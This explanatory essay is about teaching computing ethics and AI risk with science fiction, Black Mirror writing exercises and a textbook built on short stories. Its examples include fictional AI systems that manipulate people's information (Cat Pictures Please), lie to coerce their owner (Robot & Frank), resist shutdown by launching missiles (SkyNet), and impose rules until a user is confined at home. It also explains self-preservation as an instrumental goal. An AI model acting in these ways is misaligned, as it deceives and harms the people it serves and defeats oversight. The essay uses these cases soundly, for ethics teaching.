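# Science fiction and speculative scenarios as teaching tools in computing ethics and AI risk

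## Why computing courses teach ethics with fiction

Some university computing teachers use science fiction and invented futures to teach ethics, and courses on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same. A class may need only one short story. In Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please", an AI wants to look at pictures of cats. It controls the advertisements and search results people see to try to make them happy, so that they will upload more pictures. Summet and Bates (2020), in *Science Fiction as an Entry Point for Ethical Frameworks*, turn the story into a session of 50 to 75 minutes for engineering and computer science students. The students first summarise what the AI wants and list its techniques. They then discuss whether its good intentions make its actions acceptable, and how they would feel on learning that their parents had been manipulating their information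 to make them happy. Finally, they move beyond the story to discuss what responsibility the makers of a technology bear for harm they never intended. The questions don't name any moral theories, because Summet and Bates assume that the students haven't studied any.

### Four things students do

Science fiction is fiction set in worlds that differ from ours mainly in their science or technology. The simplest way to use it in class is to have students read or watch it, and a few minutes of film can be enough. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) builds a lesson on short clips from *Robot & Frank*, a film about a retired jewel thief with dementia and the robot that looks after him.

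Students can also write the story. In *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) start from the complaint, common to most technology scandals, that the company should have seen the harm coming. They use *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology and its consequences, to give students practice in ethical speculation, which means imagining the harms a technology could do and how people might prevent them. Two related methods come from design and engineering. In science fiction prototyping, the writer creates a short story about a real technology to explore its consequences before anyone builds or deploys it. A design fiction is an imagined product, document or user story from a possible future, meant to provoke discussion of a technology.

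In role-play, students take a part in the story. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites Shapiro and colleagues, who used role-play to show students how technical experts, government officials and the public see the same problem. A tabletop exercise is a guided role-play in which participants act as decision-makers while a scenario unfolds.

Finally, students may study a speculative scenario, an invented but reasoned account of how events might unfold, presented as possible and not as fact. A scenario can read much like a short story, but its readers have to judge how likely the events are, which they don't need to do for a story about an AI that likes cats. Readers of a scenario about the next five years may be too absorbed to judge this well. Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation, and they link it to changes in belief.

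### Students who want answers, teachers without training

Computing students spend most of their degree on problems with answers they can check. *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith et al., 2026), an account of teaching with science fiction at six institutions, contrasts these problems with ethical questions. A programming exercise comes with a benchmark, such as producing a given output efficiently. Deciding whether to build the system at all requires judging the benchmark itself, which has no answer key. At Simmons University in Boston, one of the six, first-year students on a pre-engineering track wanted a system that would determine right and wrong, and they found it frustrating to weigh competing benefits and harms.

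Many students use utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest good for the greatest number, as a substitute for the answer key. Burton and colleagues observed in 2017 that most American students with no background in ethics are utilitarians by default and find it the most usable theory. But they can misapply it. When considering a plan to replace factory workers with robots, they may reach a neat answer by counting the gains to owners, shareholders and customers while leaving out the workers and everyone who depends on their wages.

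Their teachers are often unfamiliar with ethics too. Carol Spradling surveyed 700 undergraduate computing programmes, of which 36% replied (summarised in Computing for Sustainability's *Posts from SIGCSE*, 2008). Computer science staff did most of the ethics teaching, and 77% of them had no special training for it. Unfamiliarity was still a problem when Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States in the winter and spring of 2022–23 (*Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, 2025). Among those who left ethics out of their courses, about a third gave their own unfamiliarity with the subject as a reason, and 57% cited a lack of room in the syllabus. Only seven of the educators who did teach ethics said they had all the resources they needed.

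Lack of training is less of a problem in courses devoted entirely to ethics. Barkhuff and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of 115 technology ethics syllabi found that philosophy was the teachers' most common degree. The problem is therefore likely to be worst when a programming or AI lecturer adds a single session on ethics to a technical course. One remedy is outside help, but *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers on the subject and found that only 23 mentioned involving an expert from another field.

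A story with ready-made questions helps a computing lecturer who is nervous of moral philosophy, but leading the discussion takes skills the lecturer may not have. Summet and Bates expect technical staff to be uneasy about leading any discussion, so their advice is basic: open with a few minutes of writing, and count slowly to ten before calling on anyone. The lecturer could also end up teaching literary criticism instead of ethics. Layton (2010), in *Using the College Science Fiction Class to Teach Technology and Ethics*, recounts the experience of James Gunn, a science fiction writer who taught in the English department of the University of Kansas. When Gunn assigned novels, the discussion drifted towards how novels work and away from the science and technology in them.

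### Stories and case studies

The established alternative is the case study, a short description of a real or invented situation that presents an ethical problem for discussion. In the survey by Barkhuff and colleagues, 56% of the ethics teachers use case studies. Case studies give the whole class the same facts, and a good one keeps some of the complexity of real life.

The main argument for teaching with stories is that students have to notice the ethical problem themselves. The writer of a case study has already decided that there is a problem, what it is and which facts bear on it. Burton and colleagues argued in 2026 that students who receive a problem framed this way skip one of the hardest parts of ethics, which is noticing it. At work, ethical problems tend to turn up in the middle of a project, when people are thinking about something else. A case study based on Kritzer's story would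 describe a company's system that alters search results to improve its users' lives without their consent, and students would discuss whether this is permissible. In the story, the AI explains itself, begins by declaring that it does not want to be evil, and is likeable, so a reader can be well into the story before thinking of manipulation.

Burton and colleagues give two more reasons. Fictional characters have personalities, worries and blind spots, so a reader can see how a particular person comes to make a bad decision, whereas a case study tends to offer an "engineer" with no such traits. An unfamiliar setting also gives students some distance from subjects such as warfare or elections, on which they may already have fixed opinions.

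These arguments have older roots in philosophy. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Martha Nussbaum argued that readers of fiction care about the characters and share their uncertainty, but that personal jealousy and anger do not warp their judgement because the story is not their own. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams asked why philosophers should not take their examples from life, and replied that what they offer in place of literature "will not be life, but bad literature". Teachers hope to train moral imagination, which is the ability to notice ethical problems, picture their effects on others and think of more than one response. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) traces the idea to John Dewey, who in 1922 described moral deliberation as a kind of imaginative inquiry. On Steven Fesmire's later reading of Dewey, people deliberate by rehearsing possible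 actions. If that is right, a story lets readers rehearse actions without anyone having to live with the outcome.

The objections to using fiction are stronger than its advocates usually admit. Fiction writers also frame the issues when they choose whose thoughts the reader hears and who gets hurt, and they can build false assumptions into the world of the story. Jordan and Silva (2019), in *Building an Argument for the Use of Science Fiction in HCI Education*, favour fiction in courses on human-computer interaction (HCI), yet they cite a classroom study in which a science fiction film's assumptions misled students. Teaching materials can also identify the issues that a story leaves students to find. In their 2017 paper, Burton and colleagues call their film lessons case studies, and each one supplies some dialogue, a list of the ethical issues and a reading of the film through three moral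 theories. A student who receives the list with the clip has little left to notice. Summet and Bates's question about another story asks students to say what the dilemma is, which leaves more for them to work out themselves.

Williams's remark does not address another alternative to fiction, first-person accounts. Barkhuff and colleagues urge teachers to assign accounts by people from marginalised groups, who bear the worst of computing's harms. Like fiction, these accounts have a narrator, a setting and particular detail, but they are also true. The 2026 report from six institutions contains mostly favourable course evaluations and student comments, but it does not compare students who read stories with students who worked through case studies. On this evidence, the claim that stories are better at teaching people to notice problems is plausible but untested.

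### Harms without precedents

Testimony requires a harm that has already happened, and most of computing ethics has such harms to draw on. *Syllabus Showcase* (Goetze, 2021) describes a course that introduces professional ethics through past failures, from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. Courses on AI have also drawn on past cases. *More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 31 AI ethics courses at 22 American universities and found that 87% covered bias, often with readings on documented cases such as COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Only 26% covered the future of AI, a topic that might include machines far more intelligent than people.

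That smaller topic has since developed its own vocabulary. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The robot in *Robot & Frank* is a comic example of alignment failing. Its purpose is to keep Frank healthy, so it lets him plan a burglary and even helps, because the work keeps his mind and body active. It also tells Frank that its makers will wipe its memory if he dies of a bad diet, but later admits that it doesn't care about its memory and said this only to coerce him. The lie works because Frank expects the robot to want to survive. Theorists of AI risk expect something similar of capable systems, even those with no fear of death, because a machine that is switched off cannot pursue its goal. Staying switched on would then be an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with its final goal. Catastrophic risk is the chance of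 harm on the scale of whole societies, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens human extinction or permanent disempowerment. An alignment failure in a powerful enough system could lead to either kind of harm.

No such catastrophe has occurred, so teachers have no survivors' accounts or accident reports to assign. Smaller events can illustrate part of it. Burton and colleagues pair a scene from *Terminator 2*, in which the military AI SkyNet launches nuclear missiles after its operators try to shut it down, with the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2015, when automated trading systems drove share prices into sudden falls. They point out that the damage was billions of dollars, not billions of deaths. Laboratory experiments on AI systems can also show parts of the mechanism. But students still have to imagine the step from a trading loss or a laboratory result to a catastrophe.

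Fiction therefore serves a different purpose in teaching algorithmic bias than in teaching catastrophic risk. A teacher of algorithmic bias who assigns a story could have assigned a court case instead, and can check the story against it. A teacher of catastrophic risk uses a story or scenario because there is no record of real cases, so students have nothing to show them which parts are far-fetched. This is one reason critics call such material sensational. More teachers now face this difficulty because catastrophic risk has begun to reach general courses. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes an undergraduate course that opens with how the media depict AI and covers alignment and existential threats in its thirteenth week.

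### From the English department to the AI course

College courses on science fiction began as literature courses. Layton reports that Gunn distinguished three ways of teaching them: as great books, as the history of a genre, or as a way into social issues. Most English departments chose the great books. A few teachers took other approaches, including a professor named Spinks, who in the early 1980s paired utopian and dystopian fiction with historians and critics writing about technological change, first at Trinity University in Texas and then at Bucknell in Pennsylvania. Scientists and engineers also used science fiction, mostly to teach physics or biology. Layton found that ethics had usually been secondary to some other purpose, but he made it more central in his own class at DeVry University. Groups of students listed every ethical question they could find in a reading, worked out several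 answers to each, and then drafted a code of conduct.

Computing departments followed, and Jordan and Silva list eight courses at five American universities that used science fiction in teaching related to human-computer interaction, including the University of Kentucky's course on science fiction and computer ethics. In a 2017 paper, Burton and colleagues extended the approach to instructors who wanted to add some ethics to a general AI course or build a separate one. They provided a primer on three moral theories and three worked lessons, two on the films and one on bias in machine learning. They gave one paragraph to superintelligent AI, which they treated as a problem of low probability and extremely high stakes. They went further in their questions about SkyNet, two of which would suit a course on alignment today. They asked whether it was rational to deploy the system, given its perfect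 operational record, and what constraints could have kept it from finding a solution its designers had not foreseen.

It is hard to say how common fiction has become. Burton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that narratives, especially science fiction, had become a popular way to draw students into ethics, but the largest recent survey, by Barkhuff and colleagues, gives no figure for fiction. The six methods teachers reported most often were discussion (82%), lectures (80%), case studies (56%), reflective papers (43%), exercises applying moral theories (37%) and debate (27%). Brown and colleagues mention assignments inspired by science fiction as one approach among many but do not count them. Ethics teaching of any kind is far from universal. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites one study in which 33% of 250 computing programmes required a separate ethics course,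 and another in which 55% of 100 American programmes required ethics in some form.

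## The science fiction and computer ethics course and its textbook

The University of Kentucky's course on science fiction and computer ethics grew out of an alternative to exams. Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist there, used to begin her AI class for final-year students by asking their permission not to give exams. According to *Science Fiction as an Introduction to AI Research* (Goldsmith and Mattei, 2011), students could instead review a book, film or game with a lot of AI in it, survey the research on a topic, program an algorithm from a research paper, give a talk, or write a short story based on real AI research. About 2% asked for an exam. Reviews were by far the most popular choice.

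Goldsmith wanted the reviews to lead students into research. Each student picked a technology from the story, read at least two technical publications about it and judged whether it was feasible. One student researched the iris scanners in the film *Minority Report* and concluded that the software was ready but that cameras could not yet take sharp enough pictures from the distance shown in the film. Discussing the technology's social effects was optional.

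Course ratings rose after the change. On a four-point scale, students' average agreement that the course had stimulated them to read further went from 2.6–3.0 in the four earlier years to 3.6–4.0 in the three later ones. But the reviews were part of a package that replaced exams, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to science fiction and how much to having no exams. One enthusiastic student singled out "doing projects over exams".

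Ethics became the subject in spring 2013, when Goldsmith first taught "Science Fiction and Computer Ethics". *Teaching AI Ethics Using Science Fiction* (Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei, 2015) reports that 29 students enrolled in the course and that the 22 who filled in evaluations rated its overall value 3.9 out of 4 on average. The material included novels about hacking and online reputation, and Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, in which a factory worker struggles to keep up with an assembly line. The class moved from Chaplin's factory to robotic assembly lines, and then to the jobs that automated phone systems and self-driving cars might eliminate.

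Emanuelle Burton, who later taught the course at the University of Illinois Chicago, has a doctorate in religion and literature and wrote her dissertation on ethics in the *Chronicles of Narnia*. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei (2018) described the course in *How to Teach Computer Ethics through Science Fiction*, an article for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of computing's largest professional society. By then the course had been taught five times at Kentucky and twice in Chicago.

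Burton and her co-authors mainly argue that students should use ethical theories to describe a situation before they judge it, and they have their students do this because each theory draws attention to different details. Professional ethics courses usually use the theories to reach a verdict. Burton and her co-authors reason that nobody can predict the problems today's students will face at work, so practice in spotting and describing problems should stay useful longer than a set of answers. They also worry that a student can score 100% on an ethics exam and then ignore ethics on the job. Their evidence that the course helps with this is student evaluations, full enrolments and teaching awards, none of which measures how graduates behave.

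Students start the term with the codes of ethics of two professional societies, and nearly every class agrees that the codes are not enough by themselves. They then study utilitarianism, deontology, where the basic question is what one's duty is, and virtue ethics, where it is what kind of person one should be. For each theory, they spend one class on a philosophical reading and another on a short story. The rest of the term covers topics such as surveillance, social media, self-driving cars and robot carers, usually with a story and some articles. An earlier draft of the article, *How to Teach Computer Ethics with Science Fiction*, includes the syllabus for spring 2017, when students read Isaac Asimov's "The Dead Past" in the first week and again in the last.

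### The textbook

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei then wrote a textbook with Cory Siler, a doctoral student who had given guest lectures on the Kentucky course, and Sara-Jo Swiatek, who has a doctorate in ethics. MIT Press published *Computing and Technology Ethics* in February 2023. After an introduction, the book has a chapter of about 75 pages on ethical frameworks. The main four are deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and communitarianism, which starts from people's ties to their communities. The chapter also covers three more recent approaches: responsibility ethics, which centres on how people respond to and answer for one another; feminist ethics, which emphasises care and power; and the capabilities approach, which concerns what people are actually able to do and be. In an AIhub interview also titled *Computing and Technology Ethics* (2023), the authors said it was important to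 them to go beyond the traditional Western "big 3". The remaining chapters are on managing knowledge, personhood and privacy, technology and society, and professional ethics.

Twelve stories by contemporary writers fill roughly the last third of the book. In Elizabeth Bear's "Dolly", a detective investigates a household robot that has killed its owner. Martin L. Shoemaker's "Today I am Paul" is about a robot that looks after a woman with dementia. Other stories deal with remote warfare, online news and the sale of personal information.

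Each story in the textbook has a "story frame", a short introduction with questions for students. "Story points" in the chapters link each story to two or three concepts. Instructors can request a teaching guide for each story.

The materials for Ken Liu's "Here-and-Now", which Burton and colleagues printed in 2018, illustrate the different roles of the frame and the guide. In the story, a schoolboy named Aaron earns money through an app on which anyone can post an anonymous, paid request for information. He recognises the licence plate in one request as his father's. His mother has been using the app to find out whether her husband is having an affair. The frame for students includes a question about why the app calls its payments "bounties" and not fees. The guide advises the teacher to spend 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron before letting the class discuss apps in general. It also includes details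 for the teacher to raise when students settle on too neat an explanation. For example, Aaron loves finding things out about other people but hates giving up information about himself, and he has never wondered whether he should fulfil a request until one involves his own family.

The published guides follow a similar pattern. According to MIT Press's overview of *Computing and Technology Ethics*, a section called "It's not that simple" identifies places where readers tend to assume only one interpretation is possible, and a "Distraction warning" lists topics that can derail the discussion. The introduction warns against "shaking down" a story for its ideas, because the clutter of the characters' lives is what makes ethical problems hard to see. The authors have also trained teachers, including in a three-hour online workshop in March 2023, *Teaching Computer Science Ethics Using Science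 Fiction*, where participants drafted their own materials.

### A lesson on "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is not in the anthology, but students on the original course kept returning to it in later discussions. Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei's 2016 teaching guide, *Using “The Machine Stops” for Teaching Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains how to use it.

Vashti lives alone in a small underground room. At the press of a button, the Machine gives her food, music, a bath or a bed. She speaks to thousands of acquaintances through tubes and blurry images, and hardly ever meets anyone. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person. She travels by airship, and is horrified when sunlight enters her cabin and an attendant touches her. Kuno tells her that he has found a way to the surface, and that the authorities have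 threatened to expel him into the open air, which would kill him. She goes home fascinated and disgusted.

Some years later, Kuno calls to say that the Machine is stopping. Jarring noises interrupt the music, the fruit is mouldy and the bathwater is dirty. People complain to a Central Committee, and after a while they stop noticing. Then the communication system fails during one of Vashti's lectures, and people fight and die in the tunnels. Vashti finds Kuno, and they talk and touch for the last time before a crashing airship destroys the city.

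On the 2017 syllabus, students read Forster's story in week four, during the classes on virtue ethics. After a reading that introduces the theory, they read the story and complete an "ethical description exercise", which they bring to class, annotate during the discussion and hand in at the end. Burton and colleagues have published only the version of the exercise for "Here-and-Now", but its questions suit Forster's story equally well. Students summarise the central ethical problem in two to four sentences, using the theory's concepts. They explain what could be gained or lost and which characters could do something about the problem. They then choose one of these characters, describe what the character does, and propose a better action by the theory's standards. They also explain what argument the ending makes.

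A student writing about Vashti could identify the central problem as the Machine having trained people to want only what it provides. They risk losing every ability they no longer use. Kuno can act because he has begun to recover some of his. In the exercise, students apply an assigned theory but must find the problem themselves, which is the skill the course is meant to teach.

The theories lead to different readings of the scene where Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, about his escape. Burton and colleagues first read it through deontology, as a conflict between two kinds of law. Vashti takes her duties from the Book of the Machine, which she kisses before consulting. According to the Book, the duties of parents "cease at the moment of birth". Kuno follows a law he finds within himself. Immanuel Kant, the most influential deontologist, held that a moral law must be one that a person's own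 reason endorses, and that following someone else's rules without examining them is a moral failure. On this reading, Vashti is in the wrong even though she breaks no rules.

In virtue ethics, the same conversation is about what sort of creature a human being ought to be. Vashti's disgust matters more than her obedience. She has lived by the Machine's norms for so long that light and touch revolt her, though no rule requires this. Kuno admits that what he did was not "mechanical", their society's word for decent behaviour, although on Burton and colleagues' reading it was technically legal. A student who looks only for laws will miss the significance of that word. Virtue ethics also explains how Kuno changed through habit. He began by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he was tired. This made him strong enough to explore further, and exploring gave him the idea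 of getting out.

The 2016 guide uses the story to discuss dependence on technology in general. Students list what keeps them alive and entertained, from industrial farming to their phones, and discuss what they would want a machine to do for them and what rules its builders should follow. The setting helps because, as the three authors observe, it is hard to discuss attention with students absorbed in their phones.

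The story also applies to AI. People rely on the Machine so completely that they lose the skills to live without it, and by the end nobody understands it as a whole. It never turns against them, as robots do in films about uprisings. They complain to a committee that cannot fix the faults, and they lower their standards to match what the Machine can still deliver. A class could ask who would notice if quality slipped at a hospital or software company that hands its work to AI systems, and who could still do that work by hand.

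Forster makes this case easier to argue by having the Machine break down. Students will find it harder to say what would be wrong with Vashti's life if the Machine ran perfectly for ever. A utilitarian might answer that nothing would be wrong, since everyone's needs are met as efficiently as possible. Burton and colleagues read the story as a fierce critique of that view, but they also suggest a utilitarian reply, that the fault lies in equating the good with efficiency and a better definition would give a better result. A virtue ethicist would object to Vashti's life even if the Machine never failed. Students who work through this learn to separate the risk that a system they depend on will fail from the objection to depending on it at all.

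### Six institutions

In February 2026, Burton and colleagues reported on six very different courses that had used the textbook, from a two-week unit to a full term.

| Institution | Course | Class size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois Chicago | Required ethics course for computer science and data science students | Up to 30 per section | Roughly 75% reported more empathy or compassion |
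| University of Kentucky | Ethics elective open to all subjects and to graduate students | 115, up from 45 | Many enjoyed the stories and found that they explained the theories; many skipped the chapters |
| Tulane University | Elective on the history and social effects of technology, mostly for non-technical students | 150 | 4.6 out of 5 for course materials and worksheets |
| University of Michigan-Flint | Required ethics course for upper-year computing students, taught by video call | 35 | No ratings given; the instructor asks for warnings about graphic scenes |
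| Carleton University, Canada | Upper-year computer science elective | More than 60 | Average teaching evaluation of 4.73 out of 5 |
| Simmons University | First-year writing course for pre-engineering students | 15–20 | Almost all valued the student-led discussions; mixed reviews for the fiction |

At Illinois Chicago, small groups of students discuss a story in most classes, and in the final month each student takes a turn leading the group. The 75% figure comes from students' final reflections or course evaluations. One student wrote of the main characters, "I was able to connect my life with theirs." Others credited their classmates, who had noticed motives they would have missed. The stories may have mattered mainly because they gave students something to interpret together, in which case a good film or a memoir might do as well. The figure is also uncertain because students were reporting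 a change in themselves to a teacher who had told them, or at least shown them, that she valued compassion.

Kentucky's course grew from 45 to 115 students when the department started an undergraduate certificate in AI that requires an ethics class, so the growth does not measure the method's popularity. Student comments are better evidence. One student who had not liked every story still called reading them "the most helpful way to digest the ethical frameworks".

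The Tulane rating covers much more than the textbook, which was used for two weeks of the course. The course also taught some programming and used a popular history of computing. For the ethics unit, students read "Here-and-Now" and part of the chapter on technology and society, then filled in a worksheet on the technology in the story and another technology of their choice. Of the 98 students who completed evaluations, 35 mentioned the readings and worksheets as a strength. The instructor thought students mainly gained vocabulary, because they could now say more about a technology than that it was bad or unfair.

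Carleton's course has used drafts of the textbook since 2020, but it departs from the book on many topics, and its second half consists of debates and student projects. After most story discussions, groups take roles connected with the story and argue from those positions. The 4.73 rating covers all of these parts of the course together.

The other two instructors use the stories to change how students argue. At Michigan-Flint, the class reads a story together once a week, and students must restate a partner's position to the partner's satisfaction before disagreeing with it. At Simmons, each team applies one ethical framework to every text all term. The teams then split into mixed groups, where each student speaks for their team's framework.

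None of the six accounts includes a comparison group or a test of students' reasoning before and after the course. Three of the report's six authors also wrote the textbook, and the results from Illinois Chicago, Kentucky and Tulane come from their own classes. The other three instructors are independent of the book but chose to use it, so they were probably well disposed towards it. The report does support the narrower claim that teachers can run this kind of course with 15 or 150 students, whether engineers or historians, and that most students will enjoy it.

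### What students complained about

The complaints are more informative than the ratings, partly because the textbook's own authors report some of them. A few students at Illinois Chicago said the course was "too much like an English class", and some found the textbook and the stories too hard to read. Many students there are not native speakers of English, and the instructor concedes that the material is less suited to universities with many international students or weak readers. She responds by assigning 8 to 12 well-chosen pages for a class and introducing the chapter's other ideas in discussion. This makes the course manageable, but it doesn't help students who can't follow a story whose point depends on tone or on what a character leaves unsaid. Case studies are usually plainer, which may outweigh the advantages of fiction for these students.

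At Kentucky, many students opened the textbook only for the stories, which they needed for their assignments, even though the university library had bought a licence that made the electronic version free. The instructor concluded that discussions should be tied more closely to the chapters. One student did not see what the readings had to do with computer science. Students who read only the stories see the problems but don't learn the concepts for describing them, so the chapters probably need assignments too.

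The difficulty at Michigan-Flint was that some stories contain graphic scenes that could distress students who have lived through abuse or confinement. The instructor skipped scenes in class where necessary, and he asks for a content notice before each story because students reading at home have no one to guide them. He would not remove such material altogether, because a class cannot understand a story about sexual assault without discussing the assault.

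Students at Simmons, a women-centred college with a social justice mission, were sometimes frustrated when the fiction "contrived ethically gray areas". The report contains no remedy for this complaint, which is more fundamental than the others because the course depends on stories about which thoughtful readers disagree, so its teachers choose ambiguous ones. But many wrongs in computing are clear. If a company knowingly sells a product that injures people, for example, the hard part is getting someone to stop it. Students who read a dozen ambiguous stories could come away thinking that no ethical question has a clear answer. Including cases that do have one would reduce that risk, and the textbook does refer to many real cases alongside its stories.

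### Advanced AI and catastrophic risk

The textbook covers AI mainly as a technology that people already use or soon will. Random House's description of *Computing and Technology Ethics* lists AI, privacy and computing among the issues to which the book applies its frameworks. But no chapter title refers to advanced AI or catastrophic risk, and the authors didn't mention alignment or human extinction when they described the book chapter by chapter to AIhub. The topics they mentioned included bias in automated reasoning, privacy, labour and power. The intelligent machines in the anthology tend to raise questions about care, responsibility and who counts as a person.

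The course had this emphasis from its early days. In 2015, Burton and colleagues acknowledged that a class could discuss the *Terminator* films or speculate about AI and human extinction, but they turned to the "real, present" problems of lost privacy, reliance on AI for safety, and lost jobs. That choice suited students about to start work in the industry. A teacher who adopts the textbook for a course on AI risk will therefore find a method but little of the subject matter. Forster's story, which ends with the collapse of a civilisation, comes closest to catastrophic risk of those on the 2017 syllabus, but the anthology leaves it out.

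Instructors have filled some of the gap themselves. Students at Michigan-Flint finish the course by writing a code of ethics for an emerging technology such as GPT models or image generators. The Simmons class discusses personhood using *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about a robot companion. The Carleton instructor added generative AI and the unintended consequences of technology, the closest any of the six courses comes to alignment.

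## The Black Mirror Writers Room

The Black Mirror Writers Room is an exercise that fits into a single class, and the students make up the story themselves. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who is also a lawyer and a science fiction writer, described it in *Black Mirror, Light Mirror* (2018), an essay for the magazine How We Get To Next. The Future of Computing Academy had recently suggested that computer scientists should write about the possible harms of their work in their papers. Some scientists complained that this would require speculation. Fiesler agreed that it would, and concluded that students should learn how to speculate.

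### How the exercise works

Small groups of students each take a technology or issue, such as online harassment or algorithmic bias, and push it one step beyond what exists today. Fiesler recommends a small step because she thinks the best episodes of the series stay close to real technology. One of her examples starts with software that detects illness from people's social media posts and sends them medicine. That isn't very creepy, so she asks what the software would do if it were designed only to make a profit. It might use how depressed a person seems to predict whether they are more likely to buy antidepressants or heroin, and advertise that to them.

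The group then decides what harm could follow and whose story would show it best, and writes a blurb for the episode on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. In *Black Mirror Writer's Room*, her slides for a software engineering course at George Mason University, Johnson-Matthews asks for 50 to 100 words and lets students give away the ending. Her students spend about 10 minutes thinking alone, then about 30 minutes each on group discussion, the story and the pitch. A week later they present the pitch, along with news stories that resemble their plot.

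In the second half of the exercise, students work out how to avoid the future they invented. Participants in Mozilla's workshop version, *The Black Mirror Writers' Room*, consider regulation and social change as well as design. Fiesler thinks it is too easy for students to say there should be a law, so she pushes them to say what the people building the system could do.

Fiesler calls the hopeful counterpart to an episode "Light Mirror", but the term's meaning has changed. In her 2018 essay, a Light Mirror plot is a separate story about technology making society better. In Klassen and Fiesler's later account, it is about preventing the harm in the group's own episode. The later version is harder because students have to solve the problems they raised instead of inventing an unrelated pleasant future.

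*Assignments that Blend Ethics and Technology* (Doore, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020) includes Fiesler's longer version of the exercise. After the group discussion, each student writes a fictional news article that shows the harm happening, then a reflection on how to avoid it. This gives the teacher individual work to mark.

### A home assistant that imprisons its owner

Robin Brewer used the exercise in an introductory course on accessibility at the University of Michigan. In one of her students' plots, a home assistant goes out of control and makes increasingly rigid rules, ignoring its owner's desire for company and a life outside, until the owner is a prisoner at home. Klassen and Fiesler report only this outline, but it shows how a group could complete the exercise.

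The starting point is a device that answers questions, gives reminders and operates the lights and locks. One step further is an assistant that makes its own household rules to keep someone safe. The victim could be a typical customer, such as an older woman who lives alone and has had a fall. The group's blurb might read:

> After a fall, Ruth agrees to try a home assistant designed to keep her safe. At first it reminds her to take her pills. Then it cancels her swimming class because the floor is wet, and turns away a friend who has a cold. Every rule sounds sensible. By winter, Ruth has a perfect safety score, but the front door opens only for deliveries.

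In the second half, the group has to replace "goes out of control" with decisions that somebody made. The phrase is enough for a blurb, but a designer can't tell from it what to change.

| What happens | The decision behind it | A different decision |
|---|---|---|
| The safety score is perfect while Ruth is miserable | The company counted only falls, infections and missed pills | Ask Ruth what she wants to keep doing, and count outings and visits too |
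| The rules multiply | The assistant can add rules by itself | Require Ruth's consent to each rule, and let rules lapse unless she renews them |
| Ruth can't leave | The assistant controls the lock | Let it warn her but not confine her, and fit a handle that always works from inside |
| Nobody notices | Her family sees only the score | Alert a person Ruth has chosen if she stays in for a week, by a route the assistant can't block |

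The first change improves the assistant's goal. The other three limit the damage if the goal is still wrong, which is likely because no company can list everything that matters to Ruth. If a group changes only the goal, Ruth depends on that goal being right.

The Light Mirror version can be too neat, so a teacher can then add a complication. For example, Ruth might develop dementia and start walking out on icy nights. The handle that protected her now puts her at risk, and the group has to decide who may overrule her, for how long, and who checks on the people who do.

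### Drafting laws for robots

In Fiesler's companion exercise, the class writes regulations instead of a plot. She has used it with "Be Right Back", an episode in which a widow signs up for a chatbot based on her husband's messages and later upgrades to a lifelike android. Students discuss which existing laws would apply to such a service, what new ones it would need and what the company's terms of service should include.

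Fiesler then presents specific cases, as law teachers do, because people often see the need for a rule only after something strange has happened. In one case, a divorced man wants a robot of his dead child, but his former wife strongly objects. Other cases concern whether a robot can have custody of a child, ask for a divorce or hold a copyright, and who is liable for its behaviour. Students changed their policies as they worked through the cases. The first class to try the exercise produced fairly complex regulations, and its whiteboard notes even covered the ownership of superintelligent robots.

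In her 2021 essay *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist*, Fiesler connects foresight about technology with issue-spotting, a lawyer's skill of finding the legal problems in a situation. The exercise gives students good practice in that skill, but it is weaker as an introduction to superintelligence, because questions about ownership and liability presuppose that people can enforce the answers. A teacher who wants to discuss alignment could ask how the class would enforce its rules on a robot that is cleverer than its owner and has different goals. Fiesler wanted students to practise on distant technology so that they could spot the issues in something they might build next week; she wasn't proposing real legislation for such robots.

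### What twelve instructors reported

Fiesler shared her slides freely, and dozens of instructors have used them. For the 2022 study, Klassen interviewed 12 university instructors: eight in the United States, two in Canada and two in Britain. To find them, Klassen and Fiesler contacted people who had added their names to an open document, linked from the slides, where instructors could record that they had used the exercise. They also advertised the study on social media and approached people who had posted publicly about the exercise. Two of the 12 had independently invented *Black Mirror* exercises.

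Instructors whose classes went badly had little reason to sign the document or post about it, so the sample probably leans towards satisfied users. Fiesler was also studying her own exercise. Above all, she and Klassen relied on instructors' impressions, even for the finding that students enjoyed the exercise. They didn't test what the students learned or compare them with a class that had done something else.

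Many of the classes took place in 2020 or 2021, and COVID-19 appeared in many plots. In one, a medical app has replaced human diagnosis but fails to recognise the pandemic. Work, surveillance, health technology and well-meant products that go wrong were also common topics. One group wrote about an autistic job applicant who doesn't make eye contact and so can't get past an AI interview system. Another imagined a Mars colony where people have privacy, but only the wealthy can afford to live there.

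Instructors described the exercise as fun and creative, and several welcomed the chance for students to talk to one another during the pandemic. Some ran it in the middle or at the end of the course so that students could bring together what they had learned. One machine learning instructor, who was happy to explain an algorithm but reluctant to lecture about ethics, liked that the exercise let students think about ethics without a lecture.

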